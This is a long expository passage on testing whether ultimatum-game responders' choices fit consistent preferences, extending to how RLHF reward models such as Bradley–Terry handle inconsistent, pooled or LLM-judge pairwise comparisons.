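Fewer people had consistent beliefs when they gave exact percentages, which leave less room for error than broad bands. The table of results lists "22 (40%)", and the text repeats the 40%, but 22 of 40 is 55%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. Ignoring differences of up to 5 percentage points raises the number to 30 people (75%). Only one person's beliefs fit convex responders, with or without that margin.

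### Later tests

Dolgopolov and Freer used the answers of the same 123 people to test for inequality aversion. If inequality means the difference between the two payoffs, 55 people (45%) passed with no answers removed, and 107 (87%) passed with at most 5% of their answers removed. If it means how far the responder's share is from one half, the numbers were 52 (42%) and 101 (82%).

With the 5% allowance, 100 people passed both versions, so the data provide little evidence about which kind of inequality people dislike. The results also don't show that inequality aversion explains the choices better than quasi-monotonicity does. Anyone who accepted every offer passes all of these tests, and people who reject an equal split can also satisfy Dolgopolov and Freer's condition.

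*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies a different dominance order to the choices of 154 people under uncertainty. This order ranks one option above another if it gives a better chance of reaching every prize level. The paper measures how far each person's choices fall short of perfect consistency when preferences must respect this order, and how much further they fall short when the person must also maximise expected utility. It tests the difference between the two shortfalls by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random halves of each person's choices, and finds it significant at the 1% level for 140 of the 154 people. An observer could use the same method on a responder's 117 answers to compare the shortfall from requiring quasi-monotonicity with the extra shortfall from also requiring convexity.

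### Student samples

Both groups in the ultimatum experiment came from American universities, and the assumption that people accept favourable offers may not hold as well elsewhere. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders commonly rejected offers of more than half of the sum. Some disliked the inequality even though it favoured them, and others didn't want to owe a large gift that they might struggle to return. The Chinese groups in *Why people reject advantageous offers* often rejected such offers too. Someone who refused every offer above an equal split would have 54 violations in the Georgetown design, even if their preference was stable.

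Students can also differ from the general public in similar countries. Dolgopolov and Freer compared two experiments in which one person divided money with another, and looked only at people whose choices roughly fit some stable preference. Among the Berkeley undergraduates in this group, 55% fit inequality aversion and 21% fit increasing benevolence, meaning that people will pay more to help someone else as their own payoff rises. Among members of the British public, the figures were 63% and 85%. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the students made 50 choices each and the public only 11, which made the test easier for the public to pass.

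The pass rates therefore describe two groups of students. The test can be used anywhere, but in some places a high failure rate would be better evidence about D than about whether people are consistent.

### Hypothetical offers

Most of the offers that responders answered were never made. Any answer could have determined a responder's pay, but the chance was small. A student had a 1 in 2 chance of being the responder and a 1 in 9 chance of playing any particular game for money. If all 13 offers had been equally likely, each answer would have had a 1 in 234 chance of counting. The chance was even lower for very generous offers, which proposers rarely make.

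Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Careless answers would create violations and make people look less consistent than they are. But a student who wanted to finish quickly could pass the test by circling "accept" 117 times.

The follow-up experiment by Andreoni and colleagues suggests that the second problem may matter. In its standard version, 24 responders each played 20 rounds for 2.50 dollars and answered only the offers they received. Just one accepted every offer. In the 2003 experiment, responders answered every possible offer in advance, and 31 of 56 accepted them all in the standard game. The stakes and the number of rounds also differed, so the use of real offers may not fully explain the difference in acceptance.

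Most people were consistent, or nearly so, when they answered real offers. Sixteen of the 24 would have followed a single cutoff throughout if they had changed at most one of their 20 answers. But every round used the same sum and the same price, so this experiment can't show whether people stay consistent across different games.

### Rejection as a reply to intentions

The test assumes that responders care only about the two payoffs, but they may also care about what the proposer could have offered instead. A proposer who offers (6, 30) gives up 6 dollars in the 36-dollar game, but 30 dollars in the 60-dollar game where each dollar given costs 5. A responder could reasonably reject the first offer as stingy and accept the second as generous, yet the test would count this as a contradiction.

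Five of the offers that give the responder less than the proposer appear in two games each: (6, 30), (8, 20), (4, 40), (12, 24) and (12, 36). Comparing each person's two answers to the same offer would directly test whether intentions matter, but Castillo and colleagues don't report this comparison. Judging by the averages, intentions might matter, because a responder whose cutoffs matched the average highest rejections would reject (6, 30) in the 36-dollar game and accept it in the 60-dollar one.

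A responder's own offers could have a similar effect. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models people who choose an offer and a rejection threshold before they know their role, as the students did. In the model, people reject positive offers only if they are spiteful, meaning that they dislike being behind. But they also give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Someone who demands more than they offer would get nothing if everyone did the same, which gives them a reason to keep their threshold at or below their offer. Students who offered less when giving was expensive would therefore have had a reason to accept less in those games too.

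One way to allow for such motives is to treat the same allocation in two games as two different options. Andreoni's slides do this when they describe preferences as consistent for a given game. But with accept-or-reject answers, only refusals of offers in A would then count as violations, because D never ranks two offers from the same game.

The results limit how much intentions can have mattered at Georgetown. Large shifts in what people found acceptable from one game to the next would tend to produce many violations, but 44 of the 52 students who rejected something had five or fewer. Smaller shifts could go unnoticed, because D leaves most pairs of unequal offers unranked. Such shifts could also explain some of the failures of convexity, since that test compares many more offers across games. For instance, accepting (5, 35) in the last game and rejecting (5, 11) in the first is inconsistent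 with convexity. But a proposer could have offered an equal split instead of (5, 11) by giving up 1 dollar, while doing so instead of (5, 35) would have meant giving up 25.

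## What consistent choices reveal and what they leave open

Dan accepted four offers, refused four and passed the test, so at least one quasi-monotone preference fits his answers. Many others fit them too. An observer who assumes only that Dan has some such preference can rely on a prediction of his next answer if every preference that fits his earlier answers implies it.

### Predictions that every fitting preference shares

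Three new offers show the possible cases:

- Dan must accept (9, 42). He accepted (4, 40), and moving from there to (9, 42) gives him 5 dollars more and the proposer 2 more.
- He must refuse (8, 35). He refused (12, 36), which would have given him 4 dollars more than (8, 35) and the proposer 1 more.
- He could accept or refuse (9, 30). D doesn't rank it above (0, 0) or any offer he accepted, or below any offer he refused.

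The closure T doesn't rank (9, 30) against (0, 0), so some preferences that fit the choices imply accepting the offer and others imply refusing it. No further calculation from these choices could settle whether the offer would be accepted. *Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (Bossert, 1999) gives a short proof of the general result.

Castillo and colleagues point out that the same reasoning gives predictions for games Dan has never played. Suppose he and a proposer divide 48 dollars, and each dollar the proposer gives up adds one dollar to Dan's share.

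| Dan's share of the 48 dollars | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Refuse |
| 5 | Open |
| 6 to 8 | Accept |
| 9 to 11 | Open |
| 12 | Refuse |
| 13 or 14 | Open |
| 15 or more | Accept |

Dan's eight answers settle 43 of the 49 whole-dollar offers. But they imply that he would take 6 dollars and refuse 12 in the same game, which is odd because most people follow a cutoff within a game. If Dan followed a cutoff here, he would contradict one of his earlier answers and fail the test on his combined record. The observer would then have reason to doubt that he judges offers by the two payoffs alone.

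A forced prediction is also only as reliable as the answers it depends on. The prediction for (9, 42) depends entirely on Dan's acceptance of (4, 40), which could have been a mistake. The prediction that he will accept (25, 41) is more reliable, because D ranks that offer above three that he accepted.

### Choosing the next question

The offers that give the proposer at most 60 dollars and give Dan less than the proposer fill a triangle of 1,800 square dollars on a graph of the two payoffs. D alone settles none of this area. Dan's eight answers settle 62% of it, leaving 687 square dollars open.

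Asking Dan about (10, 20) would settle another 50 square dollars whether he accepted or refused, while asking about (9, 30) would settle 30 if he accepted and 22.5 if he refused. The question about (10, 20) is better because nearly half of the open area consists of offers that give the proposer less than 25 dollars, and Dan has answered only one of those, (18, 18).

An observer who cares about a particular list of offers should try to reduce the number of possible patterns of answers. Suppose the proposer gets 30 dollars and Dan gets 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11. All five offers are open, but D ranks them all in a single order, so only six patterns are possible. Asking about (9, 30) leaves three patterns whatever Dan answers, and it takes at most three questions to settle all five offers. In the 48-dollar game, however, D ranks none of the six open offers against another, so all 64 patterns are possible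 and each answer settles only the offer it concerns.

Linial and Saks (1985), in *Every Poset Has a Central Element*, prove that any finite list of open offers includes at least one that is accepted in at least 17% of the remaining patterns and refused in at least 17%. If N patterns are possible, an observer who always asks about such an offer needs at most about 3.73 × log₂ N questions. No method can guarantee fewer than log₂ N.

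A simple search does well when the offers form a grid. Suppose a new responder faces offers that give the proposer 40 to 60 dollars and the responder 20 to 40 dollars less than the proposer. With steps of 2 dollars, there are 121 offers, arranged in 11 columns by the proposer's payoff and 11 rows by the gap between the two payoffs.

1. Ask about (20, 40), which has the lowest payoff for the proposer and the smallest gap.
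2. If the responder accepts, every offer with the same gap and a higher payoff for the proposer is also acceptable. Cross out that row and move to the next larger gap.
3. If the responder refuses, every offer with the same payoff for the proposer and a larger gap is also unacceptable. Cross out that column and move to the next higher payoff.

Each answer removes a row or a column, so 21 answers settle all 121 offers. At most 19 of the 100 squares between the grid points can remain open, because acceptance can begin in only one square along each diagonal. Any two quasi-monotone preferences that fit the answers therefore differ on whether to accept offers in at most 19% of the grid's area.

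### When more data pin the preference down

However many offers Dan answers, his answers reveal only the boundary between the offers he accepts and those he refuses. They cannot rank two accepted offers unless D already ranks them. For example, a chain from (18, 18) to (7, 25) would have to pass through (0, 0) and then through a refused offer that D ranks above (7, 25). But Dan accepted (7, 25), so that refusal would be a violation.

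To learn more, the observer must let Dan choose between two offers directly. Leaving ties aside, 288 rankings of his eight offers and (0, 0) fit his answers. *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (2024) states that no method can guarantee completing a partly known ranking with fewer questions than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rankings still possible. Guaranteeing a complete ranking for Dan therefore takes at least nine questions.

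Nine options are still a tiny part of the space of allocations. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which choices between pairs eventually reveal the whole preference:

- **Space.** The options form a locally compact, separable and completely metrizable space. Pairs of positive payoffs do.
- **Local strictness.** The observer considers only continuous preferences with no thick regions of indifference. Whenever x ⪰ y, there must be options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y, with x′ ≻ y′.
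- **Closedness.** If a sequence of the preferences under consideration converges, its limit is also under consideration.
- **Exhaustive questions.** The options in the questions come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer eventually asks about every pair of them. Accept-or-reject questions fail this condition.

**Theorem.** Suppose that after each question the observer picks any preference under consideration that fits all the answers so far. If such a preference always exists, the picks converge to the same preference however the observer chooses among those that fit. If the person has one of the preferences under consideration, the limit is that preference.

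Convergence here means that if the limit ranks x strictly above y, then from some point on every pick does too, and ranks options near x above options near y. The theorem holds under the weak reading of choices because local strictness already excludes total indifference.

Fitting every finite set of answers isn't enough without these conditions. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the person always prefers the larger number. The observer asks about many numbers but never about 0. At any stage, some number 1/k lies below all the numbers asked about so far. A utility function that falls from 1 to 0 between 0 and 1/k, then climbs back to 1, fits every answer. As the questions continue and k grows, these functions rank the positive numbers correctly, but in the limit 0 ties with all of them, so the observer never learns that 0 is the worst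 option.

Each preference in this sequence is locally strict, but the limit isn't, so the set is not closed. Chambers and colleagues show that for any person and any growing list of questions, some locally strict preferences fit all the answers but converge to total indifference.

A dominance order can prevent this. In the example, assuming that larger numbers are better rules out the misleading functions, because they decrease at first. For allocations, we can use a strict version of D that requires both the other person's payoff and the chooser's lead to be higher. Small changes to two allocations don't change this comparison, and every allocation with positive payoffs has others just above and just below it. By a result of Chambers and colleagues, the theorem then covers anyone with a continuous and strictly quasi-monotone preference. The set under consideration must also include some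 preferences that are not fully transitive, because a sequence of transitive preferences can have an intransitive limit, but the picks still converge to the person's own preference.

When people make mistakes, their choices may not fit any preference. Chambers and colleagues then pick the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices. They call this the Kemeny-minimising estimator, and it uses the same criterion as the Houtman–Maks index. The observer must draw the questions at random, with some chance of reaching every region and no chance of hitting an exact tie. The person must choose the preferred option more than half the time, but the error rate can vary from pair to pair and the observer needn't know it. Under these conditions, the estimate converges in probability to the true preference.

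### How far a fitted preference can be from the true one

Even with convergence, how much an observer should trust a preference fitted to 117 answers depends on how flexible the set of preferences is. Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the set's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest group of questions for which every pattern of answers fits some preference in the set. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) applies to preferences the theorem that a set is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A set is learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some number of questions is enough, whatever distribution the questions come from.

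Quasi-monotone preferences have an infinite VC dimension. If all the offers divide the same sum and give the responder less than the proposer, D ranks none of them, so every pattern of answers passes the test. An observer who draws questions only from that game can't predict new answers from earlier ones, however many have been collected. The convergence theorem avoids this problem by requiring questions from the whole space.

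Narrower sets allow explicit bounds. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, measure the value of an option by the equal payoffs that the person finds exactly as good. For example, if Ana is indifferent between (12, 16) and (10, 10), then (12, 16) has the value 10. Suppose that these values can't change too abruptly and that the preferred option wins with a probability that stays clear of one half. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after n random questions is at most

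C·(K·√(V/n) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/d),

where V is the VC dimension, d is the number of payoffs in each option, and C and K are constants. With two payoffs, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

The bound doesn't apply to people like Dan. He ranks (12, 36) below (0, 0), and a quasi-monotone preference ranks every equal split at least as high as (0, 0), so no equal split is exactly as good for him as (12, 36).

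For choices from budgets, Gauthier and colleagues bound the distance between the true demand function and every function that fits the data, assuming a known limit on how quickly demand changes. With two goods, halving the permitted error multiplies the main term of their sample-size bound by about 32. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024), an earlier version of their work, explains why an observer needs such a bound. Even if one fitted demand function has a property such as homotheticity, the true one may lack it, because the observer hasn't examined all the other functions that fit. But if the fitted function is far from having the property, and the true one is known to be close to the fitted one, the true one lacks it as well.

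### Fitting a preference, having it and benefiting from it

After a pass, an observer might make three claims about Dan:

1. His choices fit some quasi-monotone preference.
2. He has a particular preference of this kind, and it explains his choices.
3. Satisfying that preference is good for him.

The test shows only that a person's choices fit a complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference. The recovery theorems help identify a preference, but they start from an assumption about how the person chooses. They would also assign a preference to someone who looked up each answer in a consistent list written by somebody else.

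Even sincere choices can have several explanations. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes the economist's view of choice as an action that depends on constraints and beliefs as well as preferences. The motives can differ too. In the model by Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, α measures spite and κ measures moral concern. If utility is linear in money, a responder whose own offers are at least as generous refuses anything below the share

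α/(1 − κ + 2α).

Someone with α = 1/2 and κ = 0 refuses any offer below a quarter of the sum. So does someone with α = 1/4 and κ = 1/2, who is half as spiteful but has a moral concern that the first person lacks. They respond identically to every offer, and a single preference over allocations fits them both.

Suppose Dan does prefer (0, 0) to (12, 36). He might still be worse off with nothing. Perhaps he refused in anger and regretted it the next day. Or perhaps he thinks people ought to punish stinginess even at their own expense. His preference would then be stable and considered, but satisfying it would cost him 12 dollars for the sake of something other than his own good. An official who equated preference with welfare would conclude that Dan is better off when both players get nothing.

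Gauthier and colleagues show how to put a confidence interval around the welfare effect of a price change. They measure the effect as the change in income that would restore the consumer's original utility. The interval reflects uncertainty about what the consumer prefers, but they assume that getting what one prefers is what makes one better off.

### Finding out why a record failed

A failed test shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Ana accepted (8, 14) and refused (10, 14). She may have misread an offer, changed her mind, responded to something besides the payoffs, or objected to a change that is harmless under D. Further questions can help distinguish these explanations.

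| What may have gone wrong | Further data | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Repeat both offers several times | The conflict rarely returns |
| Stable tastes | Repeat the whole list on other days | Each day's answers pass, but they contradict those of other days |
| Description of the options | Vary the wording or the game, or let a computer draw the offers | Her answers pass within each version but differ between versions |
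| Dominance order | Let her choose directly between (8, 14) and (10, 14) | She repeatedly takes (8, 14) |

The description matters because people may care about more than amounts of money. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews experiments suggesting that people's preferences depend on the words used to describe the available actions. If so, two offers with the same payoffs but different wording are different options, and an observer who records only the payoffs may mistake consistent choices for contradictory ones.

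The direct choice between (8, 14) and (10, 14) also removes the proposer, whom Ana may have wanted to punish. If she takes (10, 14), D is right about this pair as plain allocations, but she may still have refused earlier because of how the proposer behaved.

Castillo and colleagues used several tasks to narrow down the cause of failures. Of the 83 Georgetown students, 21 were consistent as proposers but not as responders, and 18 of those 21 also had consistent beliefs about what others would reject. Castillo and colleagues suggest that these 18 choose rationally but don't have quasi-monotone preferences. Occasional slips could produce the same pattern. With a 1% error rate, a student has a 91% chance of making all nine proposer choices without a slip, but only a 31% chance of giving all 117 responder answers without one. Showing these students their conflicting offers again would reveal whether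 they had slipped or meant their answers.

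## Fitting a reward to pairwise choices

An observer who only wants to predict choices can skip the test and fit a reward, a numerical score that should be higher for the options a person prefers. Developers of language models do this on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

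### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two options, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A reward can therefore show only that an answer is better than another answer to the same prompt, not that it is good.

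The formula is the two-option case of the logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed for menus of any size. Suppose each option's reward gets a new random error every time a person chooses, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r(y) over every option y on the menu. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that language models pick each word, or part of a word, by the same rule. The model's internal scores replace the rewards, and the temperature setting controls the size of the errors.

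To fit the model, the observer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

Σ log P(chosen, refused),

with one term for each choice. The observer can give every option its own reward, or calculate rewards from features of the options with a simple formula or a neural network.

Because each option gets one number, the fitted preference is always transitive. The model also requires more than transitivity. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, then x must beat z about 99% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), must sum to zero around every cycle of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry assumption as strictly stronger than GARP.

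### Fitting does not test

Suppose a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, once each. No transitive preference fits these choices, but the model still returns rewards. If all three rewards are equal, each choice has a probability of 1/2 and the whole record has a probability of 1/8. Unequal rewards make the record less likely. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1, for example, make it about half as likely. The best fit is three equal rewards, as it is for someone who is indifferent and splits their choices evenly. The rewards stay equal even if the person follows the cycle in nine choices out of ten.

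The observer could notice that the model predicts these choices no better than a coin flip. But in a large data set, a few cycles among thousands of easy comparisons hardly affect the average fit. Many data sets can't contain a cycle. If each prompt has only two answers, no answer appears in two comparisons, so transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

The fit can also rank two options in the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose x beats both y and z 60% of the time, while y beats z 90% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, x has 120 wins in total and y has 130. The model therefore gives y the highest reward and predicts that x will beat y only 46% of the time.

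### Two negative weights

Ben took (5, 5) over (8, 2) and (7, 2) over (6, 6), and no quasi-monotone preference fits both choices. Suppose that an observer doesn't run the test and fits a linear reward instead:

r = w₁·own + w₂·other.

- The first choice requires 5w₁ + 5w₂ > 8w₁ + 2w₂, so w₂ > w₁.
- The second requires 7w₁ + 2w₂ > 6w₁ + 6w₂, so w₁ > 4w₂.

Together these imply w₂ > 4w₂, so w₂ must be negative, and w₁ must be even lower. With w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −1, for example, (5, 5) gets a reward of −15, (7, 2) gets −16, and the two options Ben refused get −18 each. The model then gives Ben's choices probabilities of 95% and 88%. Multiplying both weights by ten makes the choices practically certain, so the fit looks perfect.

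Taken literally, this reward implies that Ben dislikes money for everyone. An agent that maximised it on his behalf would choose (0, 0) over any positive amounts.

Weights with an unexpected sign occur in real data too. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used nine scores for the quality of long answers to predict which of two answers people preferred. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, but relevance had −0.31 and grammar −0.04. The formula predicted 68% of choices correctly, about as many as the language models they tested did. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers got high relevance scores but lost the comparison. Relevance may also overlap with completeness, which has a large positive weight, so the negative weight on relevance doesn't show that people dislike relevant answers.

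### Requiring a monotone reward

An observer can build the dominance order D into the formula. The reward must then never fall when the other person's payoff or the chooser's lead rises. A linear reward with this property has the form

r = a·other + b·(own − other), with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

The observer can make the reward more flexible by feeding the same two inputs into a neural network with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions.

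For Ben, the best fit with this restriction is a = b = 0, which gives each of his choices a probability of 50%. The fit was nearly perfect without the restriction, but the drop could mean only that a linear formula is too crude. The cycle test rules out every quasi-monotone reward, linear or not.

If D is wrong about a person, more data won't correct the restricted reward. If a spiteful responder always refuses (10, 10), the model will still predict at least a 50% chance of acceptance after a thousand refusals. Similarly, forcing the weight on relevance to be positive would help if the score measures relevance, but would do harm if it mostly measures wordiness.

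Research on reward models also uses "monotonicity" to describe whether adding a preference for an answer to the data can lower that answer's reward. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that it can. Ben's second choice is an example. Starting from weights of zero, one training step on his choice of (7, 2) over (6, 6) moves the weights in the direction (1, −4). This lowers the reward of (7, 2) slightly and the reward of (6, 6) 18 times as much. Bareilles and colleagues prove that common methods still satisfy a weaker condition, local pairwise monotonicity.

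### How consistent one person's comparisons are

Recent studies find many direct contradictions in individual people's judgments, and few cycles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the same person rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in one data set and 240 of 673 (36%) in another. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If that person had compared the reply with one they always rated 30, their choice would have depended on when they were asked.

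Such inconsistency can change the conclusions drawn from the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Part of that gap may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't be very inconsistent.

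Ghafouri and colleagues argue against absorbing these inconsistencies into a richer model of random error, as a defender of current practice might propose, because different causes need different remedies. The observer should drop or downweight people's ratings if they have no opinion about a greeting, but should change the question if the wording sways them.

Weak preferences seem especially unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. The choices they had marked only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

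In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), people compared ways of dividing a public budget, and 69 of 76 participants (91%) had no cycle in any group of three options. One of the other seven chose [25, 50, 25] over [42, 32, 26], [42, 32, 26] over [25, 32, 43], and [25, 32, 43] over [25, 50, 25]. Three options make an easy test, though, since someone choosing by coin flip would avoid a cycle 75% of the time. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) finds that, on average, only 7.7% of violations of revealed-preference conditions depend on transitivity, while the rest involve direct reversals.

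### Cycles that come from pooling people

A reward model usually learns from many people at once, and they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined one set of comparisons in which people clearly favoured opposite answers in 24% of the examples. Some disagreements are milder, with one person seeing a tie where another picks a winner. These made up 63% of the disagreements among five people who each judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026).

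Pooling can create a cycle even if everyone is consistent. Suppose that three people compare (10, 3), (6, 6) and (5, 13):

| Person | What the person wants | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | The most money for herself | (10, 3), (6, 6), (5, 13) |
| Hugo | The highest minimum payoff | (6, 6), (5, 13), (10, 3) |
| Iris | The largest total | (5, 13), (10, 3), (6, 6) |

Two of the three people choose (10, 3) over (6, 6), two choose (6, 6) over (5, 13), and two choose (5, 13) over (10, 3). Each person has a complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference, but the pooled choices form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives the three allocations equal rewards, which misdescribes each person's preference.

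Pooling can also distort the strength of preferences without creating a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* reports an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Given the first two numbers, Bradley–Terry predicts 88% for the third. All three numbers can be reproduced exactly by a population in which each person has one of four fixed rankings and never chooses at random. In that population, 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, while 39% rank fruit snacks first.

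If three people rank 60 answers independently and at random, the chance that their pooled choices contain at least one majority cycle is over 68%, by an argument in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), and it approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. Real opinions are not random. *BallotRank* (2026) finds that one candidate beat every other by majority in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish local elections and in 74% of 22,309 online polls. Such a winner gives the pooled choices a clear best option, though there may still be cycles among the losers.

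If the data record who made each choice, the observer can test each person separately. Otherwise, the observer can try to infer groups from the pooled choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this for human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. A ranking that put protecting children and pregnant women first accounted for 59% of comparisons, one that put protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives first for 26%, and a third for 15%. Such estimates depend on the model's assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the observer can't identify the underlying groups from pairwise choices alone and needs rankings of at least three answers.

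### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two of these judges compare answers from three models at a time, showing each pair in both orders. Jahan and colleagues ran a similar check on three judges.

| Judge | Share of triples with non-transitive verdicts | Source |
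|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models being compared were similar in quality. All five judges are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, whose cycle rates may differ.

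When Xu and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all instructions, no cycles remained between models, but rankings still depended on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry rewards raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single scale can therefore be a useful summary even if some individual verdicts contradict each other.

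An observer can count cycles before fitting anything. If a judge compares every pair among n options, and option i wins sᵢ times, the number of three-way cycles is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

For three options that each win once, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) applied this measure to three small language models that prioritized homeless households or emergency patients. The Llama model's comparisons contained the fewest cycles. The Qwen model's contained the most, even though its rankings changed least from one run to the next, so stable rankings don't prove that a model's judgments are consistent.

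Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed constant as the number of cases grew, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced rewards predicts a steep fall. This isn't good evidence against Bradley–Terry, because their smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones. The expected share is therefore the same at every size, whatever produced the comparisons.

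### Language models' own choices

Language models do well on revealed-preference tests when the options are simple and numerical. *Revealed Rationality* reports that a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 found an average Afriat index above 0.997 in each of four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Those tests used two goods and few budgets. Later work found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made it much less consistent. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models' choices between gambles against two probabilistic versions of transitivity, and only one model violated both.

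Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models menus of portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. Their monotonicity check resembles a test with a dominance order, because a model should choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. The models were almost perfectly monotone and transitive, and all were risk-averse. But moving a portfolio to another position on the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse. The logit formula rules out the second effect, since the odds between two options can't depend on a third. The models had to answer with a single letter, so these results describe their immediate choices, not their choices after reasoning.

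Chawla and colleagues found much less consistency in harder comparisons. Seven models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, in both orders and with varied wording. Two tasks were factual (city populations and the half-lives of isotopes), and two called for judgment (jokes and Moral Machine dilemmas). In the dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the tasks, the inconsistencies were larger than random error around a single scale could explain.

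Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several transitive rankings, much like a group of people. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new comparisons better than one ranking did, especially for half-lives and the dilemmas. But for some models, such as Gemma 4 31B on the dilemmas, the mixture reduced to just one ranking even though the first test had ruled out a single ranking, so something else must explain those inconsistencies. On factual questions, the extra rankings may just be errors. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

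### Models without a single scale

Some researchers respond to cycles by giving up the single scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer several numbers instead of one reward. In the simplest version, an answer x has two numbers, a(x) and b(x), and the log-odds of choosing x over y are

a(x)·b(y) − b(x)·a(y).

If b is 1 for every answer, this reduces to a(x) − a(y), which is Bradley–Terry. But if three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time. With enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. It also processes each answer only once, whereas a model that reads two answers together has to process every pair.

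The second change is to the goal of training. Usually, developers maximise the expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In equilibrium-based training, they look for a policy (a rule for producing answers, possibly at random) that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The solution wins at least half the time against any rival. In the earlier example where x beats both y and z 60% of the time, the solution is always to choose x, although Bradley–Terry gives y a higher reward than x. For the pooled choices of Gita, Hugo and Iris, the solution is to choose each of the three allocations a third of the time.

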